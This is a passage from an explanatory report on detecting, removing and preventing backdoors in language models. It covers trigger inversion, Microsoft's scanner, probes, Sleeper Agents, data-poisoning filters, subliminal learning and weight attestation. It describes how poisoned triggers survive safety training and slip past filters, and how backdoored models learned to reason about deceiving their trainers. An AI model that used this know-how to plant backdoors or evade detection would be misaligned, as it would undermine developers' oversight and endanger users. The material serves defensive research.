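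Two networks can behave identically but store their weights in a different order, which makes weight analysis harder. The paper behind the weight-analysis scores in the table deals with this by sorting the weights by size before comparing them. On small image classifiers trained from different random starting points, sorting raised the score from 0.54 to 0.87.

The approach can be fragile. The February 2023 method was nearly perfect on image classifiers, but five months later it barely beat guessing on object detectors. Reese and colleagues also found that many backdoor detectors were extremely sensitive to how the evaluators had trained the models, including the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights).

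Weight analysis is even harder for large language models. They have a lot of spare capacity, so a backdoor can be spread across billions of weights in small changes that are hard to tell apart from normal variation. The detector also has to be trained on comparable models, and a frontier developer has only a few. The developer could fine-tune backdoors into copies of its own model, but a detector trained on those copies might miss a backdoor introduced during pre-training.

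Even when weight analysis works, it produces only a suspicion score. It doesn't give the developer a trigger to try out.

### Working backwards to a trigger

Trigger inversion searches for a small change to a model's input that has a suspiciously large effect on its output. For an image classifier, the software adds a patch to pictures from one category and adjusts it until the model puts them all in another category. If a tiny patch is enough, an attacker may have trained the model to respond to something like it.

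Text is harder to search than images because software can't adjust a word by a small amount, as it can the brightness of a pixel. Some TrojAI teams instead searched over mathematical blends of words, then gradually forced each blend towards a single real word. This worked well on text classifiers, which have a short list of possible outputs. A language model can write anything, so the search has no specific output to aim for.

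A team from Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts built BAIT, a tool that searches for a backdoor's output instead of its trigger. A model trained to produce a fixed malicious sentence tends to complete it when given the first word, even without the trigger. BAIT therefore tries each word in the vocabulary as a starting point and looks for a continuation to which the model assigns unusually high probability. It averaged 0.98 in the team's tests on 125 language models and scored 1.00 in TrojAI's April 2024 round. But BAIT relies on the output being a fixed sentence, so it would not be much use against a backdoor that writes a different security flaw for each piece of software.

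The perfect score in the April 2024 round also came from an easy test. There were only 12 hidden models, the triggers and outputs were fixed, and every backdoor worked in more than 95% of triggered tests. The evaluators later ran the four detectors with perfect scores on models whose backdoors worked less often. The results varied widely, and the worst was about as good as guessing. This weakness isn't universal, because in a similar experiment with question-answering models, unreliable backdoors typically lowered detectors' scores by less than 0.05.

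It is a serious weakness where it does occur, because an unreliable backdoor can still be useful to an attacker who gets many attempts.

Trigger inversion can also raise false alarms, because it can find inputs that have a large effect on a model even though nobody planted them. For example, a clean image classifier may learn to recognise cows partly by the grass around them, and then mistake other animals on grass for cows. Reese and colleagues call such accidental shortcuts "natural trojans".

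They conclude that large language models make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible". This seems too strong for backdoors in which a fixed phrase triggers a fixed output, given their own programme's results. It is more convincing for triggers that depend on an abstract idea or the course of a conversation, which the April 2024 round didn't include. The programme also left larger frontier models, advanced reasoning models and AI agents for future research.

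### Microsoft's scanner

Microsoft's scanner, published in February 2026, gets its list of possible triggers from the suspect model itself. It relies on three signatures of a backdoor:

- **Leaked training data.** Backdoored models tend to memorise poisoned examples more strongly than clean ones. When the researchers gave such a model only the marker that opens a user's turn, it often wrote out poisoned examples, including the trigger.
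- **Unusual attention.** Attention is the mechanism that determines how strongly each token influences the processing of others. The tokens of a trigger influence one another strongly but have little direct influence on how the model processes the rest of the prompt. The model's output also becomes much more predictable.
- **Fuzzy triggers.** Part of a trigger, or a garbled version of it, is often enough to set off the backdoor, so the scanner doesn't have to recover it exactly.

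*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words quite different from the original trigger could also make backdoored models give harmful answers.

The scanner collects 510 outputs from the model and picks out recurring fragments of text. It puts each fragment in front of a few ordinary prompts and measures the attention pattern, the predictability of the output and how much the answer differs from the usual one. It then tests the ten most suspicious fragments on more prompts. If any of them changes the model's behaviour enough, the scanner flags the model.

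Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. It detected 36 of 41 models (88%) whose backdoor produced a fixed hostile sentence, and five of six whose backdoor produced insecure code. In one of those five, the scanner found a string that looked nothing like the real trigger but more than doubled the rate of security flaws. In the cases it missed, the trigger either wasn't on the list of recurring fragments or didn't rank among the ten most suspicious.

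Microsoft's researchers also ran BAIT on some of the same models. It caught about 77% of the backdoored Llama models and 43% of those based on a small Qwen model, while Microsoft's scanner caught 83% and 67%. Developers often get better results from their own tool than from a rival's, but BAIT's lower scores here are another reason not to rely too heavily on its perfect TrojAI score, which came from only 12 test models.

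The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. This is encouraging but weak evidence that false alarms are rare, because a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13.

Half of the training examples for these backdoors were poisoned, so the models had many chances to memorise the poisoned text. Hu and colleagues poisoned only 0.1% of their web text and then put the models through post-training, so the scanner might recover much less. Zeng and colleagues made a backdoor by editing neurons directly, so there may be no poisoned text for the model to leak.

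Bullwinkel and colleagues say that the scanner assumes no knowledge of the hidden behaviour. This is true of how it searches for fragments, but less true of how it decides whether to flag a model. For fixed outputs, it checks whether the answers become alike, while for insecure code it uses a separate program to count security flaws. A new kind of behaviour would need another test. The scanner flags a coding model only if a fragment at least doubles the rate of flaws, so a rise of 19%, like the one reported for Qwen3-Coder, would be far too small.

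Microsoft says the scanner works best on backdoors that produce fixed outputs and recommends using it alongside other defences. According to the paper, the experiments mainly covered fixed triggers, and an attacker could train a backdoor to ignore inputs that only nearly match its trigger.

Triggers based on a theme appear to be much harder to recover. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested whether a model would leak training data that revealed its backdoor, which responded to obsessive talk about a fictional franchise. Only one of 512 samples from the model was related to the theme, and that one would not have set off the backdoor. The test used a single sampling setting and short outputs, so it wasn't a full trial of Microsoft's scanner. The paper's own detection score ranked the related sample second out of 512, but the samples ranked first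 and third were essentially noise, so a reviewer would still have to work out which one mattered.

### What an alarm is worth

Even a good scanner can produce mostly false alarms if backdoors are rare. Suppose a repository holds a million models and 100 of them have backdoors. A scanner that catches 90% of the backdoored models and wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones would raise 90 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be correct.

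A second check on the flagged models would help a great deal. If it had the same error rates as the first scanner and its mistakes were unrelated, it would leave 81 correct alarms and about 100 false ones. In practice the mistakes would probably overlap, because an accidental shortcut in a clean model could fool both scanners. But Reese and colleagues found that combining detectors from several teams worked better than combining those from one team, though the benefit was less consistent on models held back for a final check.

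Trigger inversion has the advantage of giving the reviewer a suspected trigger to test. If that trigger makes the model write a malicious command in response to hundreds of unrelated requests, the reviewer has good evidence of a problem, even without knowing who caused it.

Suppose instead that a frontier developer is checking one new model and initially sees a 1% chance of a backdoor. With the same scanner, an alarm would raise that estimate to about 48%, and no alarm would lower it to about 0.1%. These figures hold only if the scanner's 90% detection rate applies to the kind of backdoor the attacker used. If the scanner finds fixed trigger phrases but the attacker's backdoor is triggered by a situation, the absence of an alarm should hardly change the developer's estimate.

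### Reading a model's internal activity

A probe is a simple classifier that reads the numbers a model computes internally as it handles a request. It may detect when a backdoor activates, even if nobody has found the trigger. A developer could run probes while customers use the model, and block answers that the probes flag.

In 2024, Anthropic researchers tested probes on models with backdoors they had planted. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), which reviews that work, reports scores above 0.99 on the scale TrojAI used. The researchers built some of the probes without using the trigger, from generic pairs of contrasting examples. According to the review, such a probe might fail on another family of models, or on a backdoor trained to evade it.

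TrojAI's evaluators trained probes on 40 backdoored language models. Using the best layer of each model, the probes' scores averaged 0.935. The signal usually reached nearly full strength by the fourth of 32 layers. Scores were highest, averaging 0.998, for models trained to produce the backdoor's output immediately after the trigger. The average fell to 0.865 when the output could appear anywhere later in the text.

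The evaluators trained these probes on examples containing the trigger, which a real defender wouldn't have. Their results are good evidence that an active backdoor leaves a readable signal, but they don't show how a defender would learn to recognise it. The earlier probes built from generic examples come closer to solving that problem, but they may work less well on subtle sabotage. A model that has learned to write worse code for one customer may have no internal signal that distinguishes this from ordinary work.

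A probe can detect that something is happening but doesn't explain it. For more detail, researchers often use sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into many features that are easier to interpret. *LLM Forensics* (2026) applied them to models with 1 and 8 billion weights that switched from English to French or German when a prompt contained a trigger. Some features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but didn't necessarily control the switch in language. Turning off certain other features did suppress it, so a defender who blocked only the detecting features might leave the backdoor working.

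These researchers knew the trigger when they chose the features. TrojAI's evaluators had less success with a question-answering model whose trigger was an ordinary English word. They trained sparse autoencoders without using any information about the backdoor and couldn't identify a feature associated with it.

Qin, Hua and colleagues worked on a problem closer to the one a government auditor would want solved. They assumed that the auditor knows which harmful action to worry about and has to find the situation that triggers it. They searched for changes to the model's internal activity that would produce the action, then tried to interpret those changes as a description of the trigger. They recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

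### Has anyone proved that backdoors are undetectable?

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some backdoors are undetectable to two kinds of tester. Both results concern much simpler models and don't cover language models as companies train them.

The first tester can only submit inputs and look at the outputs. An attacker can hide a backdoor from this tester by building a digital signature check into a classifier. An input with a valid signature gets whatever answer the attacker wants, and the classifier handles all other inputs normally. Valid signatures can only be made with a secret key, so to trigger the backdoor the tester would have to forge one, which is infeasible if the signature scheme is secure. The attacker can do this to any classifier, but a tester who can see inside the model might spot the part that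 checks signatures.

The second tester can see all the weights and the training data. For this tester, the proof covers particular simple models in which some weights are random numbers that training never changes. The attacker draws those numbers from a slightly altered distribution that contains a backdoor. For one type of model, telling the altered numbers from unaltered ones would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe has no efficient solution. The paper proves a similar result for a simple neural network, assuming that a different problem also has no efficient solution.

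The second proof doesn't apply to ordinary language models, because their training adjusts weights throughout the network. The first proof suggests a limit on what outsiders can learn by querying a closed model. But an attacker would have to build the signature check deliberately, and nobody has shown that poisoned web text could teach a model to verify signatures.

The theorem also proves only that undetectable backdoors can exist, so most real ones could still be detectable. This is consistent with Microsoft's scanner finding 36 of 41 simple backdoors. The theorem matters most when an attacker swaps in a whole replacement model, but nobody has proved whether undetectable backdoors are possible in that case for language models.

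A defender might avoid the need to detect backdoors by treating every model as if it had one. Reese and colleagues cite work by Goldwasser and colleagues as evidence that removing backdoors could be practical even where perfect detection isn't.

### Sleeper Agents and the limits of safety training

Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic published the best-known attempt at removal, *Sleeper Agents*, in January 2024. They trained some models to write secure code when the prompt indicated one year and vulnerable code when it indicated the next. Other models answered helpfully until a trigger made them repeat a hostile sentence. The researchers then tried to remove the backdoors with three standard kinds of safety training: fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. In adversarial training, they looked for prompts that provoked the bad behaviour and trained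 the model not to respond to them that way.

The backdoors survived all three. They were most persistent in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers. Adversarial training sometimes made the backdoor harder to find, because it taught the models to recognise the trigger more precisely. They stopped misbehaving on the researchers' prompts but still responded to the real trigger almost every time.

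Bullwinkel and colleagues later used a slightly modified version of the insecure-code task to test their scanner. A backdoored version of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, wrote vulnerable code for about 88% of coding prompts that contained the trigger and about 15% of those that didn't.

*Sleeper Agents* is nearly three years old, and the researchers planted its backdoors deliberately and thoroughly. A backdoor from a few poisoned web pages might be easier to remove. But the backdoors in Boisvert and colleagues' agents also survived further training on clean tasks.

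### What later removal methods achieve

Removal works much better when the defender has found the trigger, because the defender can then train the model to answer normally when the trigger is present. One TrojAI team retrained text classifiers using triggers recovered by its own software, and the attack success rate fell from 98.7% to 5.8%. This method deals only with the triggers the defender knows about, and some of TrojAI's language models had several.

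*From Poisoned to Aware* proposes another way to get the trigger from a poisoned model. The method uses reinforcement learning to train the model to reason about its own behaviour and state what triggers the backdoor, then uses the answer to build defences. This would be very useful if it worked on backdoors of unknown type. A defender would have to test whether a stated trigger was real, as with the confessions that auditors extracted from secretly loyal models.

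Other methods try to remove a backdoor without finding the text that triggers it. Targeted latent adversarial training disturbs the model's internal activity to push it towards bad behaviour, then trains it to behave well despite the disturbance. The defender still needs some idea of which bad behaviour to target. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the technique improved backdoor removal in the models tested.

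In a more drastic approach called selective amnesia, a TrojAI team trained a classifier on randomly labelled data until this erased both the backdoor and the classifier's ability to do its proper task, then retrained it on a small set of correct examples. This is feasible for a classifier with one task, but a small set of examples could hardly restore everything a frontier language model has learned.

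TrojAI measured the trade-off between removing a backdoor and damaging the model with a score called fidelity:

fidelity = (share of attack success removed) × (share of normal performance kept)

If a treatment cut the attack success rate from 100% to 20% and kept 90% of the model's normal performance, its fidelity would be 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. For a clean model, the first factor is set to 1, so fidelity depends only on how much performance the treatment preserved.

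The language-model results were poor. In a late-2024 snapshot of the leaderboard, covering 21 test models, the best entry had an average fidelity of 0.52. After its treatment, the backdoors still worked in 66% of triggered tests. Another entry reduced that to 40.5%, but the models' average score on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam with four choices per question, fell to 25%, the score expected from guessing. With the best entry, the models averaged 58% on MMLU.

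Backdoors were easier to counter in image classifiers. One method compares the model's internal activity on each new picture with its activity on 300 reference pictures, and corrects it where necessary. It reached a fidelity of at least 0.94. The correction happens while the model runs, so the backdoor stays in the weights. The method's developers had also trained it on many other backdoored classifiers, which a defender of a frontier model wouldn't have.

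Reese and colleagues conclude that completely removing a backdoor is an unsolved scientific problem, and that a defender can't be certain a treated model is clean. As in ordinary testing, the defender may not know the trigger. If so, a treated model that passes every test may have lost the backdoor, or the tests may have missed it again.

### Going back to an earlier checkpoint

A developer that has saved its checkpoints can discard the compromised model and resume training from a point before the tampering. Repeating only post-training is much quicker than retraining from scratch, which would take about eight weeks for Olmo 3. A company that only downloaded the finished weights can't do this unless the original developer also published its checkpoints.

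The developer first has to work out when the backdoor entered. If an insider poisoned the post-training data, the last pre-training checkpoint may be clean. If the poisoned data came from the web, every checkpoint trained on it may carry the backdoor, even if no test reveals it. The developer also has to find and remove the poisoned data, or the retrained model could learn the same backdoor.

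## Can poisoned data be kept out of training?

Developers can keep some poisoned data out of training, but nobody has published a filter accurate enough to clean trillions of tokens. Locked storage and approval by a second person work better, though only against people who tamper with data the developer already holds. Careful records do little by themselves to prevent poisoning, but they can make it much easier to trace a backdoor to its cause.

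### Recording where data came from

A developer can start protecting its data during collection by recording where and when it got each item. Banerjee and Aarne recommend storing a stable web address and a timestamp for all pre-training data. The NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), which British, Australian and New Zealand agencies helped write, recommends a signed ledger that staff can add to but can't rewrite. *TAIBOM* (2025) proposes a standard record for each dataset, with a version number, a hash, a timestamp and a digital signature.

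These records help once a developer has a reason for suspicion, though they don't reveal whether a page is poisoned. For example, if a developer learns that a stranger bought an expired domain in March, it can use timestamps to discard the pages it collected from that domain after the purchase and keep the older ones.

Hashes are less useful for web text than for a fixed dataset. The NSA points out that a web crawl has no trusted curator and no original version to compare with. It suggests looking for consensus instead, for example by trusting a picture's caption only if the same pairing appears on many websites. An attacker would then have to plant a false caption on many sites. But most web pages contain text that appears nowhere else, so a developer that applied this rule to ordinary text would lose most of its data.

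### What filters catch

Developers' existing filters mostly screen for quality, and poisoned text can be well written. Graf and colleagues simulated planted comments on pages, and the Olmo 3 filters let through 5.5% of them, not much less than the 7.2% that passed when the pages kept their ordinary comments. The filters removed most of the planted text, but only because they remove most pages of that kind.

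*Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines a poisoning service that opponents of AI run to feed faulty code to the programs that collect training data. About two-thirds of the samples contained invented facts, broken logic or misused programming tools. Yet 93.6% of them passed a public filtering system for code, compared with 95.0% of genuine code. Some of the service's output has already reached Common Crawl. The service is a form of protest, and nothing in the study suggests a backdoor, but a state's poisoned code would go through the same kind of filter.

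Filters designed to find poison do better. *TraceGuard* (2026) tested one on 19 poisoned datasets that pair images with text. The filter caught 98.4% of the poison on average, while three rival filters caught between 7% and 47%. It also wrongly flagged 5.4% of the clean data.

The NSA calls filtering "a best-effort endeavor" and considers it impractical to prescribe exact methods. Published work has also found poisoned data that passes inspection.

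### Why a filter has to be so accurate

Banerjee and Aarne work through an example of how much poison could get past a very good filter. They assume that:

- The model has 5 trillion weights and its developer trains it on 20 tokens per weight, which makes 100 trillion tokens.
- A backdoor takes 250 poisoned documents averaging 1,150 tokens each, or about 287,000 tokens, however large the model is.
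- The filter removes 99.9% of the poison and never removes anything clean.

A filter that catches 99.9% of poisoned tokens forces the attacker to plant 287 million for 287,000 to get through. That is still only 0.00029% of the training data. If the filter catches 99%, the attacker needs 29 million, or 0.000029%.

A filter that multiplies an attacker's work by a thousand is well worth having, especially against one person with a grudge. But an intelligence service could probably do the extra work, and the poisoned data would still be too small a share of the training data to stand out.

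The second assumption is the weakest, because 250 documents were enough for a backdoor that produces gibberish but not for one that hijacks an agent. The third assumption favors the defender, because a filter's accuracy depends on the poison used to test it, and a real attacker may use a different kind.

Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that a real filter would also remove a lot of clean data. At this scale, even a 1% false-alarm rate would discard a trillion clean tokens. That is more than 3,000 clean tokens for every poisoned one, so the developer couldn't discover the attack by reading what the filter had removed.

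False alarms probably fall more heavily on unusual text, such as security research or code that handles passwords, and a good coding model needs to learn from both. If the losses were random, losing 1% of the data might not matter much, since the Olmo team discarded more than 96% of the web documents it started with.

### Protecting the filters

An intruder who can read a developer's filters gains useful information, but one who can change them can let poisoned data through without touching the training data. Banerjee and Aarne worry that someone could replace a good filter with a worse one, or interfere while the developer is still building the filter. Some filters are trained models, so an attacker could also poison the data they are trained on.

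They want more than one person to approve any change to a filter, and every change to be recorded in a tamper-proof log. They also suggest dividing the work, so that one team looks for spam, another for hidden messages, and no ordinary insider knows the whole system. They admit that this slows the work, which could make the filters worse, and gives more power to the few people who understand the whole system.

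Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to help. The Allen Institute published its Olmo 3 filters, which lets attackers study them but also let Graf and colleagues measure how much planted text the filters miss. Anthropic, by contrast, redacts parts of its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a public list of its safety and security goals, partly to avoid telling attackers too much about its protections.

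A developer can check that a filter still works by planting known malicious samples and seeing whether the filter catches them. Banerjee and Aarne call this canary testing. If a sample that the filter caught last month gets through today, someone may have tampered with the filter, or an engineer may have broken it by accident. A pass is less informative, because the samples cover only attacks the developer already knows about. The developer also has to remove any samples that got through, or the test could poison the model.

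### Locking the data after collection

Once the data is in storage, the main threat comes from intruders and insiders. Banerjee and Aarne recommend write-once storage, which lets people read a file but not alter it. They also recommend keeping copies in several locations and regularly checking the files' hashes.

Under the NSA guidance, anyone who permanently changes an item in the database saves the result as a new entry and signs it. The developer checks the database's certificate when it accesses the data for a training run. If the check fails, the developer should abort the run and audit the whole database. Leaving thousands of chips idle is expensive, and the cause of the failure will often be an innocent error. Developers would find it easier to act on a failed check if they checked the data well before the run.

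Write-once storage also preserves any poison that was already in the data, which helps investigators as long as nobody can delete it unnoticed. But the guidance says developers may need to delete old material, so someone must be able to delete stored data.

Requiring a second person's approval for changes and deletions would make it much harder for an insider to act alone. The insider would need an accomplice or a careless colleague. A careless colleague is probably easier to find, because someone who approves hundreds of routine changes a week will stop reading them closely. A junior employee may also find it hard to refuse an executive.

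Developers change data a great deal before training on it, for example by removing duplicates or adjusting the mix of sources. Banerjee and Aarne want a log of every change. If the log includes hashes of the data before and after each step, an investigator can rerun a step on the stored input and check the output against the logged hash. If the step is deterministic, a mismatch would mean that something happened outside the recorded process.

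These controls slow researchers down, which Banerjee and Aarne say is why the industry hasn't adopted them. Anthropic aims to have central records of all its critical AI development by 1 January 2027. It plans to have AI search the records for suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems, partly to check that nobody has manipulated the training of its models.

Anthropic has stopped routinely reviewing a sample of its post-training data for serious conflicts with the published principles that it trains its Claude models to follow. Anthropic's *Previous goals* reports that the review found nothing that existing checks weren't already catching, and that a later re-run also flagged nothing. This is reassuring about obvious problems but weak evidence that the data isn't poisoned, because a sample can easily miss something rare. If 100 examples in a million were poisoned, a random sample of 1,000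 would have only about a 10% chance of including one. Post-training data is small enough that a developer could have a model read all of it instead.

### Data written by other models

Developers train on a lot of text written by other models, and even a careful reader might see nothing wrong with it. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) builds on the discovery of subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described and named in 2025. A "teacher" model with some trait, such as a fondness for cats, writes unrelated data, such as lists of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers sometimes becomes fond of cats too. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that skills and backdoors can also pass between models through unrelated data.

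The effect occurs mainly when both models started from the same base model. Tang and colleagues tested this with number lists and a family of small models. When teacher and student shared a base, 97% of students preferred the chosen animal more strongly than any student in a comparison group without a biased teacher. Those students typically became 35 percentage points more likely to name that animal. When the models had different starting weights and had seen their training data in a different order, 19% of students showed a preference that strong, with a typical increase of less than one percentage point.

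Other researchers found no transfer between different base models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested transfer in both directions between an Olmo model and a Qwen model. In *Beyond Owls*, a skill that passed between copies of one Qwen model did not pass to an Nvidia model.

When the student instead learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to each possible next token, Tang and colleagues found no consistent advantage for models with the same base. This is a reason for caution, because developers increasingly use a version of this method in post-training. But most of the detailed tests used models with 160 million weights and harmless preferences, so it is unclear how much would carry over to a frontier model.

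Researchers also disagree about the cause. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains only a small set of added weights, but Tang and colleagues also produced the effect without LoRA.

Transfer is strongest when a company trains a model on text from an earlier version of the same model. Banerjee and Aarne therefore want developers to record which model wrote each example, and to be especially careful with text from the model they are currently training. If a model later turns out to have a backdoor, its developer can remove everything that model wrote, including text that looks harmless. This works only when the developer knows which model wrote the text, and web crawls also pick up unlabelled pages written by models.

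### Limiting who can contribute

Filters miss some poisoned data, so it helps to let fewer people contribute data. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, guidance that agencies from eight countries issued in March 2026, describes prevention as often more effective than detection. It recommends using trusted suppliers and keeping outside data on an isolated system until tests are complete. The NSA advises organisations not to use web-crawled data for now if they can't check it properly.

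A ministry fine-tuning a model for its own staff could follow that advice, but a frontier developer needs web data for pre-training. The developer can still be strict about post-training, where the datasets are smaller and an attacker needs far fewer poisoned examples. Banerjee and Aarne recommend extra scrutiny of data from contractors, who still have no convincing way to prove that nobody has tampered with it.

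The NSA also suggests adding more clean data, so that it outnumbers the poison and the model "forgets" what it learned from the poison. There is good reason to doubt that this works, because extra clean data made little difference in Souly and colleagues' experiments.

### Finding the cause afterwards

If a model turns out to have a backdoor, the developer needs to know which training examples caused it. Data attribution methods try to trace a behaviour to those examples, which is hard across trillions of tokens. Banerjee and Aarne consider it more manageable to pick one dangerous behaviour and look for data that could have caused it, but they still list this as an open problem.

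How hard it is to find poisoned data depends on the behaviour it is meant to teach the model. A fixed web address is easy to search for, but a search for subtle security flaws will also turn up a lot of code with similar flaws that were introduced by accident.

If a developer records where its training data came from, an investigator who finds one poisoned page can pull out everything else from the same website or supplier, including pages that look harmless. If the developer also records when each batch entered training, it can work out which checkpoints came before the poison. Without that second record, it might have to retrain the model from scratch to be confident that the poison was gone.

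## How can a developer prove which weights are running?

A developer can sign a hash of a weights file when the file is approved, then use it later to show that the file hasn't changed. Showing that a server is running that file is harder, because an intruder who controls the server can make it send false reports. Hardware attestation helps, and several companies have built services around it. Proving how the weights were trained is much harder and still mostly a research problem.

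### Hashing and signing a finished model

Suppose a developer has finished a model with a trillion weights, which take up 2 terabytes at two bytes each. The developer hashes the files with a function such as SHA-256, which gives a 32-byte result however large the input is. A good hash function also makes it infeasible to construct another file with the same hash.

An attacker who can replace the weights may also be able to replace the hash stored next to them, so the developer signs the hash with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but an attacker who swaps in another model can't sign its hash without the private key or the help of someone who is allowed to use it.

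A model release contains many files, including settings and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, and an attacker could tamper with any of them. In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a standard format for signing them all together. The signer lists every file with its hash and signs the list once (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*). If anyone later changes a listed file, verification fails.

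Signers can use their company's own keys or a free service called Sigstore, which ties each signature to the signer's online account and records it in a public log. Developers can watch the log for signatures that nobody at the company made, which can help them detect stolen accounts.

Nvidia has used the standard to sign every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. Wider use is harder to establish. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) says Google's Kaggle, a site for sharing models and datasets, has also integrated the standard, but then calls that work an experiment and a prototype. Signatures only help if someone checks them, and the *Case Study* gives no figures for how many users do so before running a model.

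A closed developer checks the weights on its own servers, so it doesn't need a public standard. Banerjee and Aarne recommend signing checkpoints and verifying them at each stage of development, which they consider the most promising defence against swapped weights.

### Checking the weights on the server

When a server loads the model, it can hash the files again, compare the results with the signed list and stop if they differ. This takes time. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) reports that an ordinary processor needs up to 26 seconds to hash a model with 1.6 billion weights. At that rate, a trillion-weight model would take about four and a half hours, so an operator in a hurry to restart a server would be tempted to skip the check.

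Most of the delay comes from working through the file from start to finish. A Merkle tree avoids this by splitting the file into blocks, hashing each block separately, then hashing the results in pairs until one hash is left. A GPU, the type of chip that runs the model, can process many blocks at once. Gan and Ghodsi's software hashed models up to 269 times faster this way, which would cut four and a half hours to about a minute. This is a rough extrapolation from a small model, but it suggests that the time hashing takes is not a good reason to skip the check.

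The software can also produce a separate hash for each layer of a model. A developer who meant to fine-tune only the last few layers can then confirm that the others stayed the same.

Gan and Ghodsi's check covers only tampering that happens before the weights reach the GPU's memory. An intruder who controls the server could change them after that. The server could repeat the check every hour, using reference hashes for each chip's share of the model, but the intruder might change the weights between checks. The intruder might also control the checking program and make it report the approved hash while the GPU runs different weights.

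### What attestation adds

Attestation gets the evidence from hardware that the intruder doesn't control. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs, describes the usual procedure. As the machine starts, a security chip records a hash of each piece of software, beginning with the lowest-level code. The chip signs these hashes with a key built into the hardware. Another computer then checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of the approved software. If an intruder has changed the software, the hashes won't match, and the intruder can't forge a signature on the approved hashes without the chip's key.

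Confidential computing combines attestation with a protected area of the machine called a trusted execution environment. Other programs and the operating system can't read the memory in this area. This makes it much harder for an intruder elsewhere on the server to change the weights while the model runs.

Attesting the software doesn't identify the weights, though. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a generic loading program that works with many models. The hardware's report on that program would be the same whether it had loaded the approved model or a backdoored one, so the evidence has to cover the weights too. BlindLlama's *Trusted Platform Modules (TPMs)* describes an early example, a server that adds a hash of its weights to the report before the security chip signs it. Tinfoil, a company that runs models for customers in protected machines, verifies the weights inside the machine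 and keeps them on a read-only disk.

If the report included the weights' hash, a customer's software could check it before sending a request. For a closed model, the hash would let customers confirm that they are using the same weights an outside auditor tested, though it wouldn't reveal anything about how the model behaves. CAISI couldn't confirm such a match for the Chinese models it evaluated, so it warned that a developer's online service might behave differently from the weights CAISI had downloaded.

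A zero-knowledge proof can show mathematically that a particular model produced an answer, without relying on trusted chips or revealing the weights. According to *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, by the US AI safety research group MIRI, such a proof slows the model down by several orders of magnitude. With a thousandfold slowdown, a ten-second answer would take nearly three hours.

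### Anthropic's design

Anthropic is one of the few frontier developers to publish a design of this kind. Its *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* presents the design as a way to keep the weights and customers' data secret, but parts of it would also make tampering harder.

The design puts a small, trusted loader in its own virtual machine. The rest of the software that serves the model is larger and changes often, so Anthropic treats it as untrusted. The weights stay encrypted until they reach the loader. To get the decryption key, the loader's machine must send an attestation to a separate keyserver, which releases the key only if the machine is running approved code with its debugging features turned off. The loader also accepts only programs that Anthropic's build system has signed, and several engineers must review a program before the system signs it.

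An intruder who took over the untrusted software therefore could not edit the decrypted weights directly or run unreviewed programs on the AI chips. Replacing the encrypted file would also be difficult, because common encryption methods such as AES-GCM reject a file altered without the key.

The protection begins only when the developer encrypts the weights. If training takes place outside a protected environment, as the white paper assumes it normally will, the finished weights are unencrypted for a period. An insider could edit them then, and the system would load the edited version like any other.

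Anthropic calls the design a sketch of early research and doesn't promise to build it into any product. When the company wrote the post, not all AI chips fully supported confidential computing, so it planned to rely on its cloud providers for physical security and for the hypervisor, the software that keeps virtual machines apart.

Other companies have put similar systems into use, mainly to protect customers' privacy:

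- Apple launched its Private Cloud Compute in 2024. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announces that it is extending the system to Google's data centres, with help from Google and Nvidia.
- A technical brief from Google on its own service, Private AI Compute, states that the trusted machines run only attested software and that administrators can't get into it.
- The Canadian developer Cohere added encrypted inference to one of its products in September 2026. It plans to publish the software that serves the model so that auditors can examine it, Kerner (2026) reports in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*.
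- OpenAI said in November that it was testing private inference, according to Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*.

A privacy service can use attestation without telling customers which weights it runs. To prove which weights are running, the developer would also have to publish a reference hash for each version of the model and include the weights in the attested report. Standards for this are at an early stage. In September 2026 the company OPAQUE released an open standard that ties weights to approved hardware, but the public demonstration used synthetic evidence and no real chips (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*).

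### What must a customer still trust?

Attestation replaces trust in one company with trust in several others. Customers who don't want to take Cohere's word for something, for example, have to trust Nvidia, whose online service compares each GPU's measurements with reference values that Nvidia has signed. In one version of Cohere's system, they also have to trust Intel, which runs a service that gives Cohere a signed token.

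The table lists the main dependencies, drawn from the white paper and from Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model*.

| Who or what the customer trusts | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| The chip maker | Someone steals the key that signs reports, or the hardware has a flaw, possibly a planted one |
| The data centre | Someone with physical access attacks the machine |
| The build system | Malicious code gets into the loader before anyone records its approved hash |
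| Whoever controls the decryption keys | An administrator releases keys to a machine that shouldn't have them |
| The model's developer | The approved software or weights are harmful to begin with |

These dependencies matter more when the attacker is a state. A criminal gang is unlikely to get into a chip maker's factory or alter a server on its way to the data centre, but an intelligence service might do either. It might also have legal power over a company on the list.

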